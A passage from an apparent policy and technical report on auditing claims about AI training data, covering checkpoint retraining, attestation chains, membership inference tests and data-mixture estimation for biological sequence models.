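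The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own outputs. The training data don't exist until training is under way, so the developer can't compute a seed from them beforehand. This limitation matters more for chatbots than for models trained on a fixed database of sequences.

### How large a false claim has to be

For a rule about "primarily" biological data, what matters is whether the tests can catch a lie large enough to move a model across the line. Suppose that biological sequences make up 60 percent of a model's training data, and the developer wants to report 40 percent. If it hides a fraction h of the run, all of it biological, the declared share is

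(0.6 − h) ÷ (1 − h) = 0.4, which gives h = 1/3.

To make a training run with 60% biological data appear to have only 40%, the developer has to hide a third of everything it trained on, including more than half of the biological data. Alternatively, it can declare all the biological data and add invented text equal to half the size of the real run. The biological share would then be 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4, and a third of the declared data would be invented.

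The smallest lie combines the two by declaring text in place of some of the biological data. Misreporting 20 percent of the run is then enough to lower the declared biological share from 60 to 40 percent, and the total number of tokens stays the same.

| False claim | To report 60% as 40% | To report 51% as 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Biological data used but not declared | 33% of the true run | 4% of the true run |
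| Text declared but never used | 33% of the declared data | 4% of the declared data |
| Text declared in place of biological data | 20% of the run | 2% of the run |

The further a developer is over the 50 percent threshold, the more of the run it has to falsify to appear under it, so a developer barely over needs to falsify very little. A regulator could therefore demand stronger evidence whenever the declared share is between 45 and 50 percent. To avoid that scrutiny, a developer whose true share was above half would have to declare less than 45 percent, which would mean falsifying at least 5 percent of the run.

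Rules about small amounts of biological data are much harder to enforce this way. If a developer claims to have used no viral sequences, or if the law limits total biological compute, a lie may involve well under 1 percent of the run.

### How many segments to retrain

If a fraction f of the segments are false and the auditor retrains n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

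If 5 percent of the segments are false, an auditor who retrains 60 at random has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of catching at least one false segment. For the same chance, the auditor needs to retrain only 14 segments if 20 percent are false, but about 300 if 1 percent are false. These figures assume that retraining a false segment always reveals that it is false.

A developer could instead spread the hidden data evenly over all the segments. Every retrained segment would then contain some, but the discrepancy in each would be smaller and harder to notice. If a third of the run is hidden this way, each segment contains 50 percent more data than declared, far more than the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues detected. The developer could also put all the hidden data into one segment, which a random selection would probably miss. But the weights should then move extremely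 far between the checkpoints before and after it, so the auditor would retrain that segment first.

An auditor has to retrain about the same number of segments however many the run is divided into, so saving checkpoints more often reduces the compute an audit needs. Retraining 60 of 1,000 segments takes 6 percent of the original compute, while retraining 60 of the 144 segments in a Pythia run would take 42 percent. For the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, 6 percent would be about ten days on the chips that originally trained it.

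Frequent checkpoints take a lot of storage, though. Common training algorithms keep two extra numbers for each weight, and an auditor needs these to resume training properly. At four bytes per number, one checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights takes 1.2 terabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints take 1.2 petabytes.

Few regulators have suitable chips for this rerun. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead rerun a chosen segment itself and save checkpoints at closer intervals. The auditor could then choose one of the shorter segments, and the two could repeat the process until a segment was small enough for the auditor to retrain on its own machines. The auditor also needs access to the developer's data, code and weights, which Choi and colleagues suggest providing on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust.

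### Why honest reruns differ

Even an honest rerun rarely produces exactly the same weights. Computers round results, so the order of additions can change the sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows that with 16-bit numbers, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 equals 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) equals 0, because −65,503 has no exact 16-bit form and the computer rounds it to −65,504. Different chips group additions differently, so one short calculation gave 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100. Such differences can accumulate over a training run.

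One solution is to make the rerun match exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the developer compute at higher precision, round the intermediate results and share its rounding decisions with the auditor. They reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, for a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2 and a 23-million-weight image model, but the developer has to store a great many rounding decisions.

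Badash and colleagues avoid this extra record. They used carefully chosen sums to work out how Nvidia's chips add and round, then wrote software that does the same on an ordinary processor. The software matched the chips bit for bit in all 100,000 random matrix multiplications they tried, and an auditor would only need to know which chip the developer had used. But they tested only single small multiplications, and have not yet reproduced a whole model or training spread over many machines.

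The other solution is to allow small differences and measure how large they can be in honest training. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this in *OVIG* with gradients, the numbers the training program uses to adjust each weight. They replayed honest training on ten types of chip from Nvidia and AMD and used the largest differences to set a limit. In later honest steps, at most 0.43 percent exceeded it. With a limit three times looser, they still detected every stretch in which the program had skipped a tenth of each batch or changed a token in the input. When a committee of five replayed 5 percent of a run, the checks added 14.3 percent to the total computation.

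Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent per segment, an auditor who retrains 60 segments would wrongly flag at least one segment in about a fifth of honest runs. The auditor should therefore rerun a flagged segment several times before accusing anyone.

Su and colleagues also found a weakness in tests that compare weights, such as the one from Choi and colleagues. They simulated a dishonest operator who changes a few chosen predictions of a language model with four billion weights while trying to pass the check. No attempt succeeded when the auditor compared weights after every step, but 31 percent succeeded when the auditor compared them every 400 steps, and all succeeded when the auditor compared them every 2,000 steps. None succeeded against the gradient check. But the manipulations were tiny. Replacing a fifth of a corpus would move the weights much further, so comparing weights is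 probably good enough to detect a large lie about the biological share.

OVIG doesn't transfer directly to regulation, because Su and colleagues designed it for customers who outsource fine-tuning. The customer publishes the dataset in advance, and the check shows whether the contractor used it. A regulated developer chooses its own data and may want to keep it secret. Su and colleagues also tested OVIG only on fine-tuning, mostly of small parts of a model.

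All of these methods start the rerun from a saved checkpoint. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that if the auditor started again from different random weights, even an honest run would end with entirely different final weights. It instead checks whether a run looks like something the declared procedure would have produced, using spot checks of selected segments and a model that detects anomalies in the training records.

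### Training Witnesses

Checkpoints are too large to save after every update, meaning each adjustment of the weights after a batch. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a short fingerprint at every update instead, and replay a random selection of updates while training is still under way. A separate attesting program runs beside the training program:

1. Before an update, the attesting program records fingerprints of the weights, of the training algorithm's other stored numbers, and of the batch of data.
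2. The training program carries out the update, and the attesting program records the new fingerprints.
3. The attesting program computes a random number from the record so far. The developer can't predict this number, which selects about 1 percent of updates for checking.
4. For a selected update, the attesting program repeats the calculation with the declared code and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry and adds it to a chain in which each entry includes a hash of the one before.

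The auditor receives this chain and checks that it is unbroken and that the released model matches a fingerprint in it. The chain also fixes the training code and limits its size, so a developer can't hide a dataset in the code.

The weights' fingerprint comes from multiplying each matrix of weights by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashing the result. This is fast enough to do at every update. Changing a row of weights without changing the fingerprint requires altering many weights in that row, so the change is easier to catch by checking individual weights at random. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a finished model's behaviour on chosen text without changing the fingerprint, but could not make a meaningful change without either failing the check or damaging the model.

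If replaying a false update always reveals it, a developer with k false updates escapes detection with probability 0.99ᵏ. For 300 false updates, this is about 5 percent. In a run of 18,000 updates, like the GPT-2 experiment, falsely declaring a fifth of the data as text would make at least 3,600 updates false, and the developer's chance of escaping would be below one in a trillion. The formal guarantee is much weaker because it allows for changes confined to very few weights, but training on a large undeclared set of proteins would change nearly all the weights.

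Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to two billion weights. By replaying 1 percent of updates, they almost always detected replaced, added and omitted sequences in any amount that other researchers have found large enough to corrupt a model. The statistical tests from Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added sequences, as Choi and colleagues had also found, which is why they turned to retraining.

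For a model with two billion weights split across two chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The model is much smaller than xTrimoPGLM-100B but larger than some well-known protein models, such as DPLM-650M.

### Searching the chain for particular data

The chain also lets an auditor check whether a particular piece of data was in the training run. For each batch, the attesting program hashes every sequence of a fixed number L of consecutive tokens. The auditor hashes the data in question the same way and looks for matches. Liu and Sharma built a public website that compares these hashes with known text collections and shows what percentage of the training data matches.

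A regulator could do the same with public databases of DNA and proteins, and the developer wouldn't have to hand over its corpus. The recognised percentage would be a minimum for the biological share, because private sequences would not match anything.

Searching the chain for data that should be absent would be especially useful for checking claims like those about the viruses left out of Evo 2's training data, which a random sample can't confirm. However, the search would find only exact matches. It would still detect a listed virus with a few mutations, because many stretches of the genome would be unchanged, but it could miss a distant relative that shares no stretch of L tokens with the listed virus.

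An auditor searching for DNA has to look for both complementary strands, because the same genome can appear as either one. If each token is a group of six nucleotides, the auditor also has to try all six starting positions, because starting one nucleotide later changes every token.

### Trusting the attesting program

The system works only if the developer can't forge the attesting program's output. The program runs on the developer's own machine, so Liu and Sharma protect it by obscuring its code and hiding its signing keys in that code. A developer who extracted the keys could forge the output, as with secure hardware.

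There is little evidence that this protection works. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to produce a false but valid chain, and it failed. They did not commission a professional security audit, and they describe some of their defences as best-effort. A developer trying to avoid regulation would have more time, more skilled people and probably several AI agents. Running the attesting program inside secure hardware would make forgery harder. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the obscured program, but it would be slower.

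Like a hardware attestation, the chain doesn't cover any training before its first entry. The auditor can rule out earlier training by requiring starting weights generated from a seed, as Choi and colleagues proposed, but a fine-tuned model still needs a chain or transcript for its parent model.

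## Testing whether particular records were used in training

Developers can only make logs, attestations and transcripts during training. If a developer made none, an auditor may have only the finished model and some records that could have been in the corpus, such as entries from a protein database. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular record was in the corpus. Most versions need the probability that the model assigns to each token in the record. An auditor with the weights can compute these probabilities, and some developers supply them to customers.

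### Comparing a model with one that never had the record

Training on a record lowers the model's loss on it, so the simplest test classifies a record as training data if its loss is below some threshold. But the loss also depends on how predictable the record is. Any good DNA model has a low loss on DNA that repeats the same few letters, whether or not that DNA was in its training data. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* when they had the seven-billion-weight version of Evo 2 continue real DNA sequences. They took the lowest-loss continuation from each of 27 runs. None matched 500 or more letters of the training data they searched, and 26 were too repetitive or too simple to count as evidence.

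A fairer test compares the loss with what it would have been if the model had never trained on the record. The classic version is the likelihood-ratio attack, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. (Researchers call these tests attacks because an outsider could use one to learn, for example, that a patient's record was in a medical dataset.) It works like this:

1. The tester trains many reference models of the same kind as the model under test. Each one gets a random half of a large pool of data, so about half of the reference models have trained on any given record.
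2. The tester computes every reference model's loss on the record, then fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the rest.
3. The tester computes the loss of the model under test and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

ratio = p(loss | trained on the record) ÷ p(loss | not trained on the record).

Suppose a record's loss averages 2.90 in models trained with it and 3.00 in models trained without it, and is normally distributed in both cases with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model under test has a loss of 2.92 on the record. That loss is about 3.3 times as likely if the developer trained on the record as if it did not, which is weak evidence that the record was used.

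Reference models are expensive, so many researchers use just one, often a model that somebody else trained, and subtract its loss from that of the model under test. Others use none and divide the loss by the record's compressed size, since predictable text compresses well.

Two rates describe a test's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the test reports as used in training, and the false positive rate is the share of unused records that it wrongly reports as used. Researchers often summarise both in one number, the AUC, which is the chance that the test scores a random training record higher than a random unused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

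### Results on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights. The AUC was below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. They attribute this partly to training on huge corpora for roughly one pass, which gives each record little effect on the model, and partly to overlap between the training data and other text. About a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia samples that the models had never trained on also appeared in the training corpus, as did 41 percent of those in unseen biomedical papers.

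These tests used either no reference model or one that somebody else had trained, so a stronger test might have done better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that involved training more than 4,000 models. The likelihood-ratio attack was run with 128 reference models against models with up to a billion weights. With the usual single pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, and going from 128 to 256 reference models barely improved it. Repeating the data helped more, and training a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. A model like Galactica, which was trained with more than four passes over its corpus, should therefore be easier to test than most chatbots.

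The newest results are only slightly better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. It carefully matched the used and unused records in wording, quality and date. Two tests reached the best average AUC of 0.68, and one of them was the simple test based on compression. Performance improved with model size up to 13 billion weights but not between 13 and 32 billion, so larger models may not be easier to test.

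Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran their test under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the one-billion-weight OLMo 2, using the institute's data in its original order, but replaced a small part of it with other documents. They selected these by making 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and losses, then randomly choosing one document from each pair. Their reference was the institute's original model, which had trained on the same data except for the replaced parts, and was a better reference than any auditor of a commercial model would have.

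The test covered 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted into the training data once. Training left a clear trace on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs, but the AUC was only 0.77. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 percent, the test found just 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. If one in 500 documents on an auditor's list had been in the corpus, more than 99 percent of the documents the test reported would be false alarms. A negative result means even less, because at this threshold the test misses 96 percent of the documents that were used.

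Some records were much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the test found 52 percent of the short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It also found about 79 percent of scientific papers that appeared eight times in the training data, though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Turning the model into a chatbot afterwards left 89 percent of the average effect. Without a reference model, however, the best test had an AUC of 0.57.

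### Why the false positive rate is usually unknown

Banaei and colleagues knew their false positive rate because they had decided by coin flip which documents to leave out. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can know this rate for a commercial model. To measure it properly, someone would have to train the same model many times without the record and count how often the test still reported that the record had been used. Outsiders don't have the data or the code to do this, and each retraining could cost as much as the original model.

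The usual substitute is to run the test on records that the developer can't have used, such as articles that appeared after training. But new articles differ from old ones in other ways too, which can make the results misleading. A well-known test had separated old Wikipedia articles, which the Pythia models had trained on, from articles written after 2023. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced the old articles with others that the models' developers had held out of training. The test still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.7, although none of the articles had been in the corpus, because it was detecting their age. Shi and colleagues later found that mismatches between used and unused records could shift the AUC by as much as 0.42.

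Matching the dates doesn't fully solve the problem. When Maini and colleagues compared used and held-out records from the same sources, the AUC for Wikipedia fell to about 0.5. For scientific papers and web text it was near 0.4, so the test tended to rank held-out records as more likely to be training data than the records actually used.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the false positive rate for the disputed record, which is the one that matters, can't be measured from other records, even well-matched ones. They imagine a record on which half of all models would have a very low loss without training on it. If the loss on every other unused record is high, the measured false positive rate is zero, while the true rate for this record is 50 percent.

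Authors sometimes propose their unpublished drafts as the comparison, since a draft resembles the published text and was never online. Zhang and colleagues reject this too, because people quote and discuss a published text, and a model can learn much of its content from their pages without training on the text itself.

The standard of proof here is what a court would need to find that a company had used somebody's work. A regulator deciding which developer to inspect could reasonably act on weaker evidence. A membership test with an uncertain error rate may justify requesting the training corpus, but not imposing a fine.

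### Evidence with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests on records that somebody planted at random. Suppose the operator of a DNA database generates 1,000 random sequences, publishes one of them, and keeps the other 999 secret. After a developer releases a model, the operator computes the loss on all 1,000. If the developer didn't use the published sequence, nothing distinguishes it from the rest, so the chance that it has the lowest loss is one in 1,000. In general, if the operator picks one of N candidates and counts the test as positive when that one ranks among the k lowest losses,

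false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N.

This requires only that the choice was random and independent of everything else in the corpus. It works without a reference model or knowledge of the training process.

Genome models can memorise planted sequences. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, trained four models on sets of 1,000 sequences, to which they added 100 random strings of 64 nucleotides, each included 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. They gave each model the beginning of a string and tried to recover the rest. With Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, they recovered every string planted among real DNA, even those that appeared once. With a small transformer, they recovered around a tenth of the strings that appeared once and 88 to 100 percent of those that appeared 20 times. With DNABERT-2, which learns by filling in hidden tokens anywhere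 in a sequence, they recovered only 12 to 15 percent, however often the strings appeared. These conditions strongly favoured memorisation, because the planted strings, counting repeats, made up almost half of the records. A single planted sequence among trillions of nucleotides would leave a far weaker trace.

Planting also has practical drawbacks. It can't help with models that already exist. Scientists would object to fake sequences in a public database unless the operator labelled them, but a developer could use the labels to remove them. A positive result also shows only that the developer used the database or a copy of it, not how much of it. That could still disprove a claim of exclusion. If an operator planted sequences only among the viruses and a model had learned them, the developer could hardly claim to have left out the viral section.

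Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which are hidden patterns that owners add to their data before publishing it. A later test checks the model's behaviour for the pattern, with a known rate of false alarms. Watermarking suits text and images better than natural sequences, because a writer can swap one word for another, but changing letters in a measured genome makes it wrong.

The remaining method is extraction, in which the tester gets the model to write out a long piece of the record. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model would almost never do this unless it had trained on the text. This argument is strong for a newspaper article but weaker for DNA, because a long piece of one genome may also be present, almost unchanged, in many others.

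### Testing a whole dataset

An auditor usually cares more about a whole database than a single protein, and can combine evidence from many records. Suppose training shifts each record's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. A test on one record would have an AUC of only 0.53. But with 1,000 suspected records and 1,000 known to be unused, the difference between the two average scores should be more than twice its standard error if the suspected records were used.

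Maini and colleagues built their dataset inference method on this principle. The tester splits both the suspected and the unused records into two parts, runs many membership tests on the first parts, and fits a simple model to learn which tests are informative for this kind of data. The tester then uses that model to combine the test scores on the second parts, and checks whether the average scores of the suspected and unused records differ by more than chance would explain. For every section of the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models, the method distinguished training data from held-out data with a p-value below 0.1. When they compared two held-out sets, the p-value was always above 0.5, so there were no false positives. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, however, since one unused dataset in ten would reach it by chance. The method needs about 1,000 records.

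Banaei and colleagues needed far fewer matched pairs. With their nearly perfect reference model, 13 pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting that a collection had been in the corpus, at a 5 percent false positive rate. When the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, they needed 14. When it was an earlier checkpoint of the same model, which any outsider could download, they needed 87, which is still manageable.

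Testing more records doesn't help if the comparison is unfair, for example because it is between different kinds of documents. Banaei and colleagues used a model that had trained on thousands of scientific papers that the reference model had not. Their model gave each token of other, unseen papers about 4 percent more probability than the reference model did. Training on a paper directly added only about a further 2 percent. When they compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

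### Estimating how much of a dataset the developer used

Dataset inference gives a yes or a no. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate what fraction of a dataset a developer used. They treat the scores of the suspected records as a mixture,

p(score) = π × p(score | used) + (1 − π) × p(score | not used),

where π is the fraction used. To solve for π, they need to know how unused records score. An earlier method, DUCI, trained imitations of the model under test, at more than 1,500 hours of chip time each for a large image generator. Łapacz and colleagues instead have a different type of generator redraw each suspected image, and treat the new versions as unused records. They also pass the suspected images through part of the same generator, so that both sets carry the same digital artefacts. The whole procedure took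 about 43 minutes.

They tested it on five image generators, with 1,000 suspected images at a time. For four of the models, the estimate was off by an average of 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the statistical method. For the fifth, the only diffusion model, the average error was 22 to 28 points, and the largest error exceeded 50. They left out the case in which the developer had used none of the images, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly indicate that a developer had used some of them.

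Nobody is known to have tried this on a protein or DNA model. The tester would need realistic sequences that were certainly not in the training data. A second protein model could generate some, but they might closely resemble real proteins that the model being tested had trained on.

The estimate is fragile whenever the underlying test is weak. Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 6 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, and it reports 5.5 percent of the records in a database. Then

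fraction used = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate) = (5.5 − 5) ÷ (6 − 5) = 50%.

This is the same correction as for a classifier that counts biological tokens, but the divisor here is 0.01 instead of 0.94, so even a small error in the false positive rate causes a large error in the estimate. The table compares this test with one that performs as well as the test by Banaei and colleagues did on Stack Exchange posts.

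| Actual false positive rate | Weak test (6% true positives, assumed 5% false positives, 5.5% reported) | Strong test (52% true positives, assumed 1% false positives, 26.5% reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point lower than assumed | 67% used | 50.5% used |
| As assumed | 50% used | 50% used |
| Half a point higher than assumed | 0% used | 49.5% used |

With the weak test, if the assumed error rates are off by half a percentage point, the estimate could be anywhere from none of the database to two thirds of it. Even if an auditor knew both error rates exactly, they would have to test about 200,000 records to estimate the fraction used in training to within ten percentage points. Łapacz and colleagues make better use of the evidence by combining several scores and using their full distribution instead of one threshold. But they acknowledge that their estimates also become less stable when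 a model leaks little information about its training data.

Even with a perfect estimate of how much of a dataset was used, an auditor would need the size of the whole corpus to calculate the biological share. BFD, the large protein database, contains 393 billion tokens, counting each amino acid as one token. If a developer used half of it once, those proteins would make up about two thirds of a corpus of 300 billion tokens, but only 2 percent of a corpus of ten trillion. The auditor may be able to work out the total number of tokens processed from the training compute and the number of weights, but would still not know how many passes the developer made over the proteins. The auditor would also have to repeat the test for every other biological source, including private ones that it has no copy of. Researchers who have tried to estimate a complete data mixture by combining membership tests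 have had poor results.

### What is different about genomes and proteins

Nemecek and colleagues also ran a membership test on their four genome models, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.79. That is higher than most results for language models, but each model had been trained or fine-tuned on only about 1,000 sequences, with enough repetition to memorise many of them. The AUC was about the same for random strings of nucleotides as for DNA from bacteria and yeast, so it probably reflects the small training sets rather than anything about biology. These results are weak evidence about how the test would perform on a model trained on trillions of nucleotides. No membership test on a protein model is known.

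Related organisms carry nearly identical genes, so a positive result is hard to interpret. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes exact membership as "a blurred target" even for ordinary text, because so much of it repeats with small changes. Such repetition is normal in biological data. A gene from one strain of a bacterium may differ by a few letters, or none, from the same gene in thousands of other strains. If the developer trained on some of those strains, the model will also have a low loss on the rest.

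Mao and colleagues tested whether Evo 2 would reproduce sequences from its training data. They prompted it with short pieces of DNA from that data, taken from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and plasmids (small rings of DNA in bacteria). For each piece, they generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters and kept groups of at least eight that were nearly the same. They then searched for matches in a part of the training data they had not used for prompts. Of 888 groups, 85 matched at least 500 letters of a training sequence. After they removed repetitive sequences and those with several matches, 22 were left.

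But some of the 22 matches also had close relatives in the part of the corpus that supplied the prompts. When Mao and colleagues excluded matches with a relative there that was at least 99 percent identical, 11 remained. Lowering the threshold to 98 percent left four, from two places in the data. The experiment required about 2.7 million continuations, so extraction is a slow way to audit a corpus, although a single clear match can be good evidence.

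How much relatives matter depends on the claim the auditor is testing. If a developer claims to have trained on no DNA at all, the auditor doesn't need to know which of two similar phages the model learned from, since either would refute the claim. But when the claim is that a particular virus was left out, training on a permitted relative could produce a low loss on that virus and lead the auditor to accuse an honest developer.

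Public databases also overlap. Most protein sequences in UniProt are translations of genes in DNA archives, and larger collections copy many of them. A positive test on UniProt's entries therefore doesn't show that the developer downloaded UniProt. An auditor who estimated how much of each database was used and added up the results would count many sequences twice. If two databases hold 100 billion tokens each and share 60 billion, using both gives a developer 140 billion distinct tokens, not 200 billion.

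The hardest part may be finding comparison sequences that resemble the suspected ones but were not in the corpus. The auditor can use newly published sequences, but many are near copies of old ones, so the model has in effect already trained on them. If the auditor removes the near copies, the remaining sequences come disproportionately from organisms that had never been sequenced before. The model will do worse on those for reasons unrelated to membership, as happened with the Wikipedia articles from after 2023.

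Researchers could adapt the experiment in *The mosaic memory of large language models* to measure how much of a membership signal comes from a protein's own record and how much from its relatives. That experiment used 200 reference texts with slightly altered copies, and a coin flip for each text decided whether the whole group went into the training data. A protein version would use families of related proteins instead. Until somebody runs it, an auditor who gets a positive result for a protein database should conclude only that the model probably trained on those proteins or close relatives of them.

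## Estimating the data mixture from a model's outputs and tokenizer

A rule about "primarily" biological data depends on the proportions of whole categories, which tests of individual records don't measure. Mixture estimation infers those proportions from the finished model or its tokenizer. Researchers have tried two approaches. One is to have the model generate a large amount of text and sort it with a classifier, which requires only the ability to send queries. The other requires only the tokenizer file, which many developers publish. Most developers of language models build the tokenizer by counting letter patterns in a sample of text, and the auditor works backwards from the result to estimate the proportions.

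### Sorting what the model writes

A language model learns to imitate its training corpus, including how often each kind of text appears. If a fifth of the corpus is computer code, a model that writes without a prompt should produce code about a fifth of the time. In *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest way to estimate a mixture from this tendency. They generated 100,000 texts without a prompt from MAP-NEO 7B, an open model with a documented corpus, and sorted them with a classifier that was right more than 90 percent of the time. The estimates were accurate for web text and code but not for the smaller categories. Some of the output was too garbled to classify reliably.

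Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, add a correction for the classifier's mistakes. Their method works like this:

1. The auditor fixes a list of categories and collects sample documents from each. Luo and colleagues used 5,000 per category to train the classifier.
2. The auditor runs the trained classifier on other documents whose category is known, and records the average probability it gives to each category. These averages form a table C, in which Cᵢⱼ is the average probability of category j for documents that really belong to category i.
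3. The model under test writes many texts in response to neutral prompts, which don't steer it towards any subject or style.
4. The classifier scores these texts, and the auditor averages the scores into a list p̄.
5. Software finds the proportions π that best explain the scores:

minimise ‖Cᵀπ − p̄‖², where every πᵢ is at least zero and they add up to 1.

Cᵀπ is the list of average scores that the classifier would give if the true proportions were π. Suppose there are only two categories, English and protein sequences. The classifier gives real proteins an average protein score of 0.9 and English an average of 0.1, and the model's own texts average 0.42. If π is the protein share, then

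0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.42, which gives π = 0.40.

With two categories, this is the same correction as for a classifier that labels tokens in a corpus. With more categories, the software solves for all of them together.

The calculation relies on two assumptions. The first is that the model's proteins and English resemble real ones closely enough for the classifier to make the same mistakes on generated and real samples. The second is that the model generates each category about as often as that category appeared in the training corpus. The auditor needs this second assumption because the equation recovers only the mixture in the model's output.

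### Results on models with known data

Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight open models whose developers had published the data mixture. Their main measure is

overlap accuracy = 1 − ½ × (sum of the absolute errors over all categories).

If the true mixture is 60 percent text and 40 percent protein and the estimate is 50 percent each, the errors add up to 20 points and the overlap accuracy is 90 percent. The table also gives the range of scores for eleven estimates made by adding up the results of membership tests.

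| Model | Categories | LLMSurgeon | Summed membership tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 94% | 29–48% |
| LLaMA-1, 7 billion weights | 6 | 95% | 28–40% |
| LLaMA-1, 65 billion weights | 6 | 94% | 23–47% |
| Amber | 6 | 79% | 37–42% |
| GPT-Neo | 17 | 62% | 49–59% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 17 | 63% | 52–56% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 17 | 66% | 33–53% |
| StarCoder | 87 | 30% | 21–28% |

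The six categories were broad, such as web text, code and books. The 17 were sections of the Pile, and the 87 were programming languages, many of which look alike. Java and JavaScript made up 13 and 10 percent of StarCoder's data, but the method estimated both at zero and Python at 27 percent, three times its real share.

Most of the accuracy comes from sampling and sorting the texts. Without the correction in the last step, the score was still 93 percent for the smaller LLaMA-1 model, and it was 26 percent for StarCoder. The method takes little compute. One type of consumer graphics card was enough for every model except the largest.

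### Adding up membership tests

The low scores in the last column are partly due to how Luo and colleagues calculated each category's share. They ran each membership test on 5,000 documents per category, counted the documents it identified as training data, and took each category's share of the total count as its share of the corpus. Several tests scored almost exactly the same as a guess of equal shares for every category, which would score 35.1 percent for LLaMA-1 and 52.3 percent for the models trained on the Pile. Even a perfect test could have scored this, because if the developer had used all the sampled documents, the test would count 5,000 in each category, whether the category made up 1 percent of the corpus or 80 percent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that these were not like-for-like comparisons.

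A sounder approach is to estimate what fraction of each dataset the developer used, then multiply it by the dataset's size and the number of passes over the data. *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced DUCI, the method mentioned in the previous section, to estimate this fraction. DUCI makes the same correction for true and false positive rates, and measures both on at least one reference model trained on a random half of the dataset.

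They tried it on 50 books published in 2023, which the original GPT-2 could not have seen. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on different fractions of the books and compared the corrected estimate with a plain count. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Fraction of the books used | Error of the plain count | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 16.8 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 15.7 |
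| 40% | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 12.9 | 4.5 |
| All | 24.5 | 5.7 |

When GPT-2 had trained on none of the books, the plain count indicated that it had trained on a third of them. False positives inflate the count when the developer used little of the dataset, and missed records lower it when the developer used nearly everything, so the count is most accurate in between. The correction helped at every level, but an average error of 17 points for an unused dataset would still be a serious problem for an honest developer.

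The correction worked better on image classifiers. With eight reference models, the largest average error was between 2 and 11 points, depending on the classifier and the images. But a developer could make the estimate worse by choosing its data selectively. In one experiment, the largest average error rose from 6 points when the images were chosen at random to 11 when the developer picked the images that mattered most for training.

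To estimate a whole mixture this way, an auditor would need a copy of every dataset the developer might have used, and reference models for each. Łapacz and colleagues say that five reference models are usually used. For the large image generator mentioned earlier, five would take more than 7,500 hours of chip time. LLMSurgeon needs samples of each category but no copy of the developer's datasets.

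### What overlap accuracy hides

An estimate can have a high overlap accuracy just by getting the largest category right. Web text made up 95.5 percent of the data for OLMo-2, a later model that Luo and colleagues also tested. Guessing "all web" would have scored 95.5 percent, while LLMSurgeon scored 89.2 percent. On the other models with six categories, LLMSurgeon beat the "all web" guess by 9 to 14 points.

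The fairest test was on OLMo-3, because Luo and colleagues fixed all their choices using earlier OLMo models before testing it. The overlap accuracy was 86 percent and the estimate for web text was very close, but the estimates for some of the smaller categories were far off. The estimates for the biomedical sections of the Pile, the closest data to biology in these experiments, were also far off.

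| Model | Category | Actual share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | Web text | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| OLMo-3 | Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| OLMo-3 | Code | 7.1% | 12.4% |
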